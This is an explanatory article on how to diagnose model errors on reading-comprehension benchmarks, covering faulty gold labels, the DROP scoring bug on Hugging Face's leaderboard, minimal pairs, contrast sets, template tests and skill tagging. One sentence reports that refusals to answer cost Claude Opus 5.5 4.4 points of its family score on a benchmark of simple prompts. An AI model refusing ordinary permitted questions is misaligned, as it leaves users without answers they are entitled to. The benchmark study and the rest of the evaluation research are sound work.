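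A careful reader could handle the Bahrain question in at least three ways: abstain, treat "isn't" as a slip and give the figure for income inequality in Bahrain, or give some other figure, which would be literally correct. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) gave its annotators a rule for such cases: anything that isn't X answers "What isn't X?", provided that it is a specific answer from the paragraph. Under this rule, any other suitable figure in the paragraph would make the Bahrain question answerable, whereas SQuAD 2.0's labels count only abstaining as correct.

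A program that tags negation by looking for "not" or "n't" would put this question in the negation subset, along with many others whose gold answer is "unanswerable". *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0's questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable. A model that abstained whenever a question contained "n't" would be right on about 85% of those questions without understanding any of them. The score on this subset mostly measures how readily a model abstains, so a model that understood negation but rarely abstained would do badly. The same bias affects the whole benchmark. Sen and Saffari's BERT model still had an F1 of 49.5 when it was given no question, largely because it did well on unanswerable questions.

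Comparing a model's score with a human score doesn't always expose such faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trained system can learn patterns that lead to the gold answer even when the text gives no clear evidence for it, whereas people who see only the text cannot. On MultiRC, where Schlegel and colleagues had doubts about 38% of the gold answers, the best system outscored people by 7.8 points. The score on a faulty subset may therefore overstate the reading ability of a model trained on the benchmark and understate that of a model that relies only on the text.

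### How the scoring of DROP failed

A scoring program can mark a right answer wrong even when the question is clear and the gold answer is correct. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, added DROP to its public ranking of language models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) describes how the company found the cause and why it removed DROP from the leaderboard.

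The first fault was in the treatment of numbers. One model wrote the correct answer, "10", left a blank line, and went on with "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The scoring program processed this as follows:

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one item.
2. It rewrote every item it recognised as a number in a standard form. The gold answer "10" became "10.0". The model's "10" kept its old form, because the item that contained it was not a number.
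3. It then separated the words and compared them. "10" and "10.0" did not match, so the answer scored zero.

A name in the same position would have matched, because the program does not reformat names. So the fault affected only questions with numeric answers, most of which in DROP require counting or arithmetic.

The second fault was the leaderboard's use of a full stop as the stop character, which marks the end of the model's answer. A model that began to write "12.25" was cut off at "12", and no model correctly answered any question with a decimal answer. The same setting explains the extra text about the census. The prompt contained worked examples, and better models tended to imitate them by answering and then starting a new passage, which continued until its first full stop. In the case above, even if the program had handled the number correctly, only one of the seven words in the model's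 output would have matched, for an F1 of 0.25.

When Hugging Face cut the existing answers at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, but this could not restore the decimals that the program had already cut off. The company estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard. The program had closely followed the official DROP code, and its treatment of line breaks had probably done little harm with earlier models that returned only an answer.

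A breakdown by tag would have made matters worse here, because the fault in the shared scoring program would have shown up as low scores on counting and arithmetic for dozens of models of different sizes and designs. A weakness that so many models share looks like strong evidence of a missing ability. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, there was a similar fault in the scoring of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the stop character was a colon. In an example that a user posted on Hugging Face, the model had to average three typing speeds and would have reached the right answer, 52, but the program cut it off after "divide by 3:".

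### The errors that remain

Faults in the test do not fully explain weak subsets, since strong models still make errors on a clean test. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested, which were current in January 2025, missed an average of 9.9 of the 164 questions that remained from SQuAD 2.0 after cleaning, 6.6 of 209 from DROP and 2.3 of 184 from HotpotQA.

In one of the remaining DROP questions, a football team scores three touchdowns after half-time, taking its total from 12 to 33. The question asks how many points the two teams scored in the second half. The other team scored none, so the answer is 21, but five models gave answers between 18 and 33. The researchers also found errors that followed a pattern, such as naming the first of two events when the question asked for the second.

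A few of the remaining errors are open to dispute. One passage explains that contractors have utility lines marked before digging a foundation so that they don't damage the lines. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?", and 20 models answered with the utility lines. Vendrow and colleagues count this as a failure because the marking, not the digging, prevents the damage. But someone who assumed the question was clumsily worded would give the same answer as the models.

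The share of errors that comes from the test also varies widely. It was only 10% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, where cleaning reduced the average number of errors from 16.6 to 15.0. Faults in a test can also hide a weakness. Going by the published shares, the average model made about 26 errors on the original 250 HotpotQA questions and about 29 on the 250 from DROP, so the two benchmarks looked almost equally hard. After cleaning, the error rate was 1.3% on HotpotQA and 3.2% on DROP, which centres on counting and arithmetic.

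## The view that only controlled changes to a question show the cause

Sorting existing questions by tag leaves all their other differences in place. Suppose a benchmark's counting questions tend to have longer passages than the rest and more often involve negation. A score of 62% on them would be equally consistent with a system that counts badly, one that loses track of long passages, or one that overlooks "not". A larger benchmark wouldn't help, because the additional counting questions would differ from the rest in the same ways.

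To avoid this problem, researchers can run an experiment in which they take one question, change only the feature they suspect, and check whether the system's answer changes as it should. Any other difficulty in the question is present in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between the answers. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci did this when they replaced "cereal" with "Mark".

### Minimal pairs

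In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in only one sound, such as "pin" and "bin". In tests of language models, it is two examples that differ only in the phenomenon being tested.

The two questions in a controlled pair need different answers. In the boat-race passage, two of the four boats had radios, so the answer to both "How many boats did not carry a radio?" and "How many boats carried a radio?" is 2, and a system that ignores "not" gets both right. The passage therefore has to change too. If only the Heron carried a radio, the answers are 3 and 1. A system that answers 1 both times has probably overlooked the negation, while one that answers 2 and 1 has more likely miscounted. CondaQA applies the same idea to whole passages, with and without a negation.

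The best-known collection of minimal pairs, BLiMP, tests grammar rather than reading comprehension. A language model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) reports that BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates, and that people agree with 96.4% of the labels.

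Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, looked at the individual judgements behind BLiMP, about 20 for each of 348 pairs. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP counts as acceptable. The judges split evenly on one such pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", so a model that prefers the second sentence has not clearly made a mistake.

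Checking labels with language models is cheaper than using people, but it introduces a bias. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate the sentences in BLiMP and a similar collection in Quebec French. They tested ten smaller models on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings contradicted than on the others. Deleting every contradicted pair, including those that people also doubted, raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. A benchmark cleaned this way would lose many of the examples that people get right and models get wrong.

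### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the minimal pair to a group of edits around one existing question. They recommend that the people who built a benchmark also make its contrast sets, as follows:

1. List the phenomena that the benchmark should cover.
2. Draw questions from its test set.
3. Edit each question or its passage by hand, changing as little as possible, usually so that the gold answer changes. Don't look at a model's answers while editing, since this would fit the edits to that model's quirks.
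4. Count a set as passed only if the model answers the original and all the edited versions correctly. The share of sets passed is the model's consistency.

DROP was one of their ten benchmarks. Many DROP questions ask which of two events happened first, and the question usually lists the events in the same order as the passage. A model can exploit this without understanding any dates. The researchers therefore swapped the events in the question, their order in the passage, or their dates. They also reversed meanings, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest", and added reasoning steps to some questions. Three people made 947 edited questions in about 16 hours. MTMSN, a strong model at the time, had an F1 of 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, with a consistency of 39.0%.

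Added reasoning steps probably explain little of the fall in scores on edited questions, although they could make those questions harder. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, 38% added steps, even though Gardner and colleagues advise against introducing new challenges. MTMSN did best on these edits, with an F1 of 67.5, compared with 53.2 where the edit reversed a meaning and 47.3 where it reordered events. The low score on reordered events is what one would expect if the model had relied on the usual order.

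The researchers also tested themselves on four of the ten benchmarks, though not on DROP. On three of the four, they scored at most 3 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. On Quoref, where the reader has to work out what pronouns and similar phrases refer to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1. Harder questions could therefore account for nearly half of the model's fall.

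Some edits inevitably change a question's difficulty. In the pair about radios, the two answers must differ, so one question involves counting more boats than the other.

### Template tests

Researchers can also write new questions that contain almost nothing except the phenomenon, instead of editing existing ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called CheckList. The user writes a template, such as "X is not a writer. Y is." with the question "Who is a writer?", and supplies lists of names and professions. A program fills the gaps in every possible combination, and the template determines the gold answer. CheckList also has tests that alter existing examples, either with a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error, or with a change that has a known effect.

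The researchers tested a BERT model that had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD. It failed many template tests that a child could pass.

| What the template tests | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Victoria is younger than Dylan. Who is less young? | 20.0% |
| Comparison using an opposite | Jacob is shorter than Kimberly. Who is taller? | 67.3% |
| Superlative | Anna is worried and Matthew is extremely worried. Who is least worried? | 91.3% |
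| Negation in the passage | Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. Who is a writer? | 67.5% |
| Negation in the question | Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor? | 100.0% |

A model trained on Wikipedia paragraphs may do badly on these artificial passages because they are unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since the model passed 80% of the first kind of test, which is written in the same style. But a failure rate on a template doesn't predict how often a model will fail on real questions, which rarely resemble the template. The last test also assumes that an editor is not an actor, though the passage doesn't rule out someone being both.

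Templates are most informative when researchers vary the words that fill them. When the passage had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", with a man's name first and a woman's second, BERT wrongly chose the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", the pattern reversed, and BERT wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The negation is the same in all four cases, so negation alone can't explain the errors. BERT apparently relied on stereotypes about who does which job. If these questions were part of a benchmark, they would all have the negation tag, and the subset score would average the four results.

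A good subset score can also be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. BERT was right on 91.5% of the test sentences that contained a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%. But on templated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT was wrong 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The film reviews apparently contained few of the kinds of negation that BERT got wrong.

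### Rewriting the questions a model got wrong

Researchers can also start from a model's errors and test explanations for them. In one SQuAD passage, John Debney arranged the *Doctor Who* theme in 1996 and Murray Gold did so in 2005. The model BiDAF answered "Debney" when asked who created the 2005 theme. It may have done so because the passage contains more than one name, or because it failed to combine information from several sentences. The error alone fits both explanations.

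*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) is a tool for deciding between such explanations. The user first writes an exact query that selects a group of questions from the whole test set, including questions the model got right. The user then writes a rule that removes the suspected cause from every question in the group, and reruns the model.

The exact query matters because verbal descriptions are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues asked ten experts to reproduce a group of errors, those with imprecise answer boundaries, from a published description. The experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, although most of the experts were confident that they had followed the description.

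For distraction, the query found 192 errors in which BiDAF chose the wrong item of the right type, such as the wrong person or date. These errors alone are not enough to show a weakness, because the count leaves out the questions BiDAF answered correctly. BiDAF was exactly right on 80% of the questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those where the passage contained other items of the same type.

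The researchers then replaced each wrongly chosen item with "#" and ran the model on the 192 questions again. It now answered 91 correctly, so the removed item had probably caused those errors. In 45 cases, it chose the same place in the passage even though the text there now included the "#", so something else must have been responsible. In the other 56, it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another item of the same type, so distraction may explain these too. A "#" in the middle of a sentence could also have effects of its own, which worried a few of the experts.

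### Separating an effect from a chance slip

All these methods compare a model's answers to different versions of a question, but current models sometimes change their answers when nothing important has changed. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), edits to logic problems that preserved their meaning hardly affected average accuracy, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models vary their answers when a question is paraphrased, especially on RACE, the set of English exam questions. Larger models and thinking reduce the problem but don't remove it, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026).

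If a model's answer changes after someone deletes a "not", the cause may be the change in wording rather than the negation. A second edit that changes the wording about as much but leaves the phenomenon alone can serve as a control. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses passive versions of questions as this control. Most models did better on these than on versions that added or moved negations, so rewording alone does not explain their errors on the negation versions. The errors were common in some models. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question in only 60.3% of cases. Enabling thinking raised this to 85.4%.

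### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combined repeated runs with varied wording on a large scale. Its benchmark has 544 short prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. Only 228 are text alone, and the other 316 include an image.

The researchers, who work at Google, first collected examples from social media of elementary mistakes by AI models. They sorted the mistakes into five broad areas, one of which was basic arithmetic and counting. After expanding the collection to 500 prompts, they found that a single prompt often involved several skills, so a failure did not show which skill was at fault. They therefore labelled the prompts in more detail, grouped them under 23 single skills, and wrote new prompts that each targeted one skill. Three of the skills had no prompts left after quality checks.

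Prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. The variants are meant to require the same skill at the same level of difficulty, so a model that lacks the skill should do badly on all four. A family is the reverse of a minimal pair, because the phenomenon stays fixed while the surface changes.

The main score is the probability that a model gets every prompt in a family right four times in a row. Each model answers each prompt six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the probability that four of them, picked at random, are all correct is:

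c/6 × (c − 1)/5 × (c − 2)/4 × (c − 3)/3

Each prompt's value is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers the score from 1 to 1/3. The benchmark score is the average over all 136 families.

On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Their family scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and a family score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, though refusals to answer account for 4.4 points of the shortfall in its family score.

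The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text prompts but 64% to 89% on prompts with images. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. More thinking also helped text performance much more. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, most of which are text only, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The counting tasks all use objects in images, so they don't measure how well models count things in a passage. Few of the text prompts resemble reading comprehension, and many involve following strict instructions or rearranging strings of characters.

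The most important result for error analysis is that failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 would mean that failures on the four prompts were unrelated. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 93.8% on individual prompts by the four-in-a-row standard. If its failures were independent, its family score would be about 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual family score was 80.5%. In most families where one of these models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four prompts.

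This is strong evidence against treating each error as a missing ability, at least for the best models. A model that couldn't do a task at all would not usually succeed on three of its four versions. But the researchers may have lowered the correlation by keeping only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed. This excluded families that were easy for models in every version and left families of more similar difficulty. The correlation also combines text and images, so it may differ for text alone.

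Different models often failed the same prompt, so the failures were not simply random slips either. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. The family had passed a manual check for ambiguity and consistent logic, so something specific to that variant probably made it difficult. Identifying the cause would require further edits to that prompt.

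### Passing the test without learning the phenomenon

Controlled tests are better at revealing a weakness than at proving that a model has overcome it. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) demonstrated this in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, using automatically generated match reports. Each report came in two versions, for example one with "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" and one with "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away". The second goal never happened, so the answer to a question about goals changes. Many models had already failed on such words in Schlegel's thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding* (2021).

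The researchers considered only the examples whose plain version a model answered correctly, to avoid penalising it for being unfamiliar with the reports. They then measured how often it also got the altered version right. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD did so 11% of the time. Adding 1,000 plain reports to its training made no real difference (9%), so unfamiliarity with match reports was not the problem. When half of the added reports were altered, the score rose to 87% without lowering performance on SQuAD.

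Schlegel and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned what such words mean. They trained it in the same way using only words like "almost", and it scored 94% on the usual test. When they moved the word to a place where it doesn't cancel the goal, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away", the model answered 0.03% of the questions correctly. It had learned to ignore any sentence that contained "almost", which was enough to pass the original test because the word always cancelled a goal there. They therefore advise against training models on the kind of examples used to test them.

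## Does a tag say what the question requires?

A score on a tagged subset is informative only if the questions in it require the phenomenon, and that depends on how the tags were made. A program that looks for the word "almost" would give the same tag to a match report that says a player "almost scored" and to one that says she "scored from almost 30 metres". Only the first requires the reader to understand that something didn't happen.

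### Present in the text or needed for the answer

Suppose the boat-race passage included the sentence "The Plover, which was not insured, finished in 47 minutes", and the question was "How long did the Plover take?" A program that searches the passage for "not" would tag this question for negation. But a reader who overlooked the word and thought the boat was insured would still answer "47 minutes", so the question doesn't require understanding the negation. "Which boat did not finish?" does require it, because a reader who overlooks "not" will look for a boat that finished.

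Tagging by presence can hide a weakness. In the invented results at the start, the system scored 80% on the 120 negation questions, or 96 correct answers, against 86% overall. Suppose that only 40 of the 120 require understanding the negation, and that the system scores 86% on the other 80, or about 69 correct answers. It then got only 27 of the 40 right, or 68%, which is 18 points below its overall score rather than the 6 points shown in the table.

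A quick way to test whether a question requires understanding a word is to delete the word and see whether the gold answer changes. This test can also fail. In the original question about radios, the answer is 2 with or without "not", but a reader who ignores the word is right only by luck. A better test is whether someone who ignored the phenomenon would still have good grounds for the answer.

Word lists also miss some questions that require negation, such as "How many boats were without a radio?", which contains no "not". Adding "without" to the list would catch this question, but also many sentences where "without" doesn't matter. The trained detector in the CoQA study improved on word lists by identifying which words a negation covers, but an answer can be among those words even when the question doesn't depend on the negation.

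A question classifier predicts a question's type from its wording, often from its first words. "How many" suggests counting, and "How many boats set off?" does require it. But "How many minutes after the Heron did the Gannet finish?" requires subtraction, and "How many pounds did the bank lend?" only requires finding "£300" in the passage. Even a classifier that uses the whole question can't determine whether the passage already states the total.

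A program that generates questions can also record how it computed each answer. In SciTrek, a benchmark on long scientific texts, the tags come from queries in the database language SQL. Such tags accurately describe how the program found the answer, but a reader may have a shorter way to find it. For example, a program would find the fastest boat in a race by sorting the times, and would tag the question as a superlative. If the passage also mentions that the Heron won, the reader doesn't have to compare any times.

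### Ten skills for children's stories

Judging need usually takes a person who reads both the passage and the question. An early attempt came from Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017), in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*. They worked on MCTest, a benchmark of 660 short stories for young children with four multiple-choice questions each. Two years earlier, another team had sorted questions from the same benchmark with rules that matched certain words, for types such as negation, numbers and time. Sugawara and colleagues instead asked two annotators which of ten skills a reader needs for each question:

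- keeping track of a list of things
- mathematical operations
- coreference, or working out what an expression such as "she" refers to
- logical reasoning
- analogy
- relations of time and place
- relations of cause
- common sense
- relations between clauses
- special sentence structures, such as a name placed next to a description

In the story used to illustrate the method, John is annoyed because his sister, Sylvia, ate his cake. Answering why John was annoyed requires only recognizing the cause. If the question uses "irritated" instead, the reader also needs common sense to connect the two words. If the answer then names Sylvia instead of "his sister", the reader has to resolve the coreference as well. The story is the same each time, so a program that looked only at the story would give all three questions the same tags.

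Of the 320 tagged questions, 61.3% required more than one skill and 10.3% required none. Coreference was necessary for 63.8% and common sense for 41.9%, but mathematical operations for only 1.6% and analogy for a single question. Scores on such small subsets mean very little. A simple word-matching system was 50.9% accurate overall but scored 100% on the three logical reasoning questions.

The typical problem with expert tags is unclear boundaries between categories. The two annotators agreed 85.0% of the time, but the researchers checked this on only 32 questions. They also found the common sense category too broad to analyse easily. In one story, a girl "enjoyed nature" and the answer is that she "likes nature". The researchers tagged this as common sense but later thought it might involve analogy, which may be one reason they found so little analogy.

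Even a correct tag of this kind describes what a human reader needs, but a model may get the answer some other way. BERT's performance, for example, dropped very little when Sugawara's 2019 study removed pronouns from the text. A model that does well on questions tagged for coreference may not have needed coreference to answer them.

### Tagging 3,200 pairs by hand

Williams, Thrush and Kiela applied the same principle on a much larger scale in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020, revised 2022). Adversarial NLI was built in three rounds. In each, crowdworkers received a text and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but would be misjudged by a model. The development sets contain 3,200 pairs that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed.

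The 40 tags form a hierarchy of up to four levels. At the top are five classes:

- numerical, which includes counting, dates and ages
- basic, which includes negation, comparatives and superlatives, and words such as "and" and "or"
- reference, which includes coreference and family relations
- tricky, which includes changes in word order, wordplay and conclusions from what a writer left unsaid
- reasoning, which includes outside facts and judgements of what is plausible

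A sixth class covers imperfections such as spelling mistakes and disputed labels. Researchers can use the hierarchy to report a score for all numerical pairs or only for those that involve dates.

One expert with ten years of training in linguistics devised the scheme and tagged all the pairs, which took several hundred hours. The expert tagged a phenomenon only if a person would need it to arrive at the label. In one pair, for example, the text describes the industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, while the hypothesis describes him as the only one. The expert tagged this pair for ordinal numbers because of "first". The text also gives the dates of his birth and death. A program that looked for dates would have tagged the pair for them, but the expert did not, because they have no bearing on the label.

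A single expert can still be inconsistent. In the 2020 version of *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, the example hypothesis that a fitness programme "was not created in a latin american country" has a negation tag, but "Raw is not an anagram of war" has only a wordplay tag. Removing "not" would reverse the correct label for either hypothesis, so by the expert's own rule both seem to need the negation tag.

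A second expert re-tagged 300 of the pairs to test how far the tags depended on one person, which took about 35 hours. In the 2022 version, the two experts agreed 72% of the time on the top-level tags and 91% on the lower-level ones. The 2020 version covers 200 pairs, and its text reports 92% agreement for top-level tags and 75% for lower-level ones. The two levels must be swapped in the text, because the table in the same version has averages of about 73% for the top level and 92% for the lower levels.

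Annotators agreed more on the narrow categories than on the broad ones, mainly because the narrow tags are rare.

### Why rare tags seem so reliable

The experts count as agreeing on a pair if both gave it the tag or if neither did. When a tag is rare, neither expert gives it to most pairs, so agreement is high even if they never tag the same pair. Williams and colleagues treat 50% as chance agreement, which is correct only for a tag that the experts give to about half of the pairs.

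Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person handed out the same number of tags at random, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two annotators go through 1,000 questions and each tags 20 for lexical ambiguity, with only 5 in common.

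1. Both give the tag to 5 questions. Each gives it to 15 that the other leaves out, so they disagree on 30. Neither gives it to the other 965.
2. They agree on 5 + 965 = 970 questions, so *p*ₒ = 0.97.
3. By chance, both would give the tag with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and neither would with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. So *p*ₑ = 0.9608.
4. κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.23.

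The two annotators agreed on 97% of the questions, but three quarters of the questions each one tagged were not tagged by the other. If each had tagged 500 questions instead of 20, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94.

The 2020 version of the Adversarial NLI study reports an average kappa of 0.34 for top-level tags and 0.29 for lower-level ones. The experts agreed on 98.99% of the pairs for one rare tag, which covers classic forms of logical argument, but its kappa was almost zero.

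The 2022 version doesn't report kappa, but it gives the number of times each expert used a tag. The last two columns of this table follow from those counts.

| Tag | Agreement | Pairs tagged by first expert | Pairs tagged by second expert | Pairs in common | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 99.3% | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.87 |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 95.3% | 17 | 5 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Negation | 94.3% | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.71 |
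| Outside facts | 54.8% | 61 | 174 | 50 | 0.18 |

The experts agreed on only 4 of the 18 pairs that at least one of them tagged for comparatives and superlatives, compared with 25 of 42 for negation, even though percent agreement was slightly higher for comparatives and superlatives. A model's score on comparatives and superlatives would therefore depend heavily on which expert did the tagging. The experts agreed well on counting, though on very few pairs.

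The two experts agreed least on outside facts, which the second tagged almost three times as often as the first. Almost any inference relies on some knowledge of the world, and it is hard to decide which facts are necessary. Tagging by need has this drawback in general, because two people can agree much more easily on whether a text contains a date than on whether the reader needs it. Leaving out imperfections, the first expert gave each pair an average of 2.25 tags and the second gave 3.02, but they shared an average of only 1.20 tags per pair.

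### The hardest tags, and the effect of genre

Williams and colleagues measured difficulty by the average probability a model gave the correct label, where guessing would give 0.33. The best of their eight models, ALBERT-XXLarge, averaged 0.64 on numerical pairs, 0.63 on basic pairs, 0.61 on reference pairs and on reasoning pairs, and 0.56 on tricky pairs.

The figures in the 2022 version don't support its claim that the tricky class is the hardest for all models. Of the five newest models, only ALBERT had its worst result on tricky pairs, while three had theirs on reference and one on reasoning. Reference was also the hardest class in the 2020 version, which tested a different set of models. Most of these differences are a few points, so the ranking of the top-level tags is not reliable.

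The lower-level tags are more informative. Four remained difficult even though each appeared in roughly a tenth or more of the pairs: outside facts, coreference, negation, and changes in word order or sentence structure. The researchers conclude that these probably require more complex knowledge, since the models should have seen many examples in training. Models also struggled with several rarer tags, such as counting, ages and idioms, but this could be because the phenomena are difficult or because there were too few examples. In the 2020 version, counting was the hardest of the numerical tags.

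The texts in the third round came from several genres, and this changed the picture considerably. These are ALBERT's average probabilities for the correct label:

| Tag | Wikipedia | Fiction | News | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Basic | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Reference | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Tricky | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

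Tricky pairs were the hardest in Wikipedia texts but the second easiest in news. Reference was the easiest class in instructions and the hardest in fiction. A developer who saw only the overall scores might try to fix a weakness that exists in only some kinds of text. But some of these figures are based on very few pairs. Only 3.5% of the fiction pairs have a numerical tag, and the rounding of the percentages suggests there were about 200 fiction pairs, so their score of 0.65 would come from about seven pairs.

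Genre also makes it harder to interpret how common a tag is. The share of numerical pairs was 40.8% in the first round, 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third. The change of texts may explain most of this fall, because most of it came in the third round, when the dataset added genres other than Wikipedia. Numerical tags are much less common in those genres than in Wikipedia, where 39.7% of pairs have one. Since every pair had to fool a model, the fall could also mean that newer models had become better with numbers, as Williams and colleagues suggest for the second round.

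### Tags inherited from another benchmark

*MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has 2,103 multiple-choice questions covering 13 skills. It tags each question according to the older benchmark it came from instead of tagging questions individually, so all 200 questions from DROP count as arithmetic.

If the rate Schlegel and colleagues found in DROP holds here, about 64 of these 200 questions require no arithmetic and belong in another subset. Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write three wrong options for each DROP question. These options may change what the question requires, because a reader can sometimes rule them out without doing the calculation.

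The researchers then kept only questions that at least one of three small language models had answered wrongly. This filter makes the benchmark harder, but it is also more likely to keep questions with wrong gold answers, and the researchers did not check the questions by hand.

The main difficulty is that most skills are each tested with questions from only one benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.0% on arithmetic, with questions from DROP, and 48.0% on world knowledge, with questions from KoRC. The model may lack world knowledge, but KoRC also has different texts, question writers and gold answers from DROP. If many of KoRC's gold answers were wrong, that could also produce the low score.

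### Language models as taggers

A language model can judge whether a question requires the tagged phenomenon much faster than an expert, because it can read the passage and question together and apply written instructions. According to *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026), leading models approach and sometimes match non-expert annotators on some linguistic tasks. But most studies report one score for a whole annotation task, which can hide that a model is good at only some of the steps.

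Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, tested the steps separately. They used 776 statements from English exams for Chinese students, where the reader has to decide whether each statement about a passage is true. Three experts marked the sentences that the reader needs and classified how the statement relates to them, for instance by repeating their words, paraphrasing them or requiring an inference. The researchers then asked eight language models to make the same judgements. Scores are out of 100.

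| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the statement is true | 84.4 | – |
| Decide whether the reader needs one sentence, needs several, or lacks enough evidence | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| Distinguish repeated words, paraphrase and inference | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Make the same distinction, but also note changes in word order | 61.3 | 83.0 |
| Count the sentences that the reader needs | 47.7 | – |

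The experts' scores are somewhat inflated, because each expert's first judgements were scored against final labels that came largely from the same three experts. Even so, the models' results are very uneven. The models could usually recognise an inference, but all eight scored between 41.0 and 47.7 on counting the evidence sentences.

Their usual mistake was to choose too few sentences, often only one. When GPT-4o listed the sentences, 88.8% of its choices matched the experts', but it found only 79.2% of the sentences the experts had marked. In one story, Love asks Sadness to take her along, and the reply in the next sentence is "I am so sad that I need to be by myself!" For the statement that Sadness wanted to stay alone, the experts marked both sentences, because the first identifies the speaker. GPT-4o used both in its explanation but then selected only the second as sufficient.

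One could defend GPT-4o here, since a speaker who is "so sad" in a story about feelings is presumably Sadness. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what a reader needs, but others are plain mistakes. In another example, the passage contains "She bought a bag of diamonds from Africa" and the statement is "The diamonds were bought from Africa", but GPT-4o concluded that the word order was exactly the same.

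Qwen3-32B scored lower with thinking enabled, falling from 65.4 to 62.6 on how much evidence the reader needs and from 78.2 to 69.4 on distinguishing between repeated words, paraphrase and inference. All of these models are much weaker than today's best, which may do better. A tagger that makes this kind of mistake would leave many questions that require several sentences out of the subset meant for them.

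Using the same model to tag and answer the questions would be even riskier. If it misses a "not", it may answer the question wrongly and also fail to tag it for negation. The negation subset would then lose some of the questions the model is most likely to get wrong, and the model's score on that subset would be too high. Tang and Qu found a similar bias when they used a language model to check the labels of minimal pairs.

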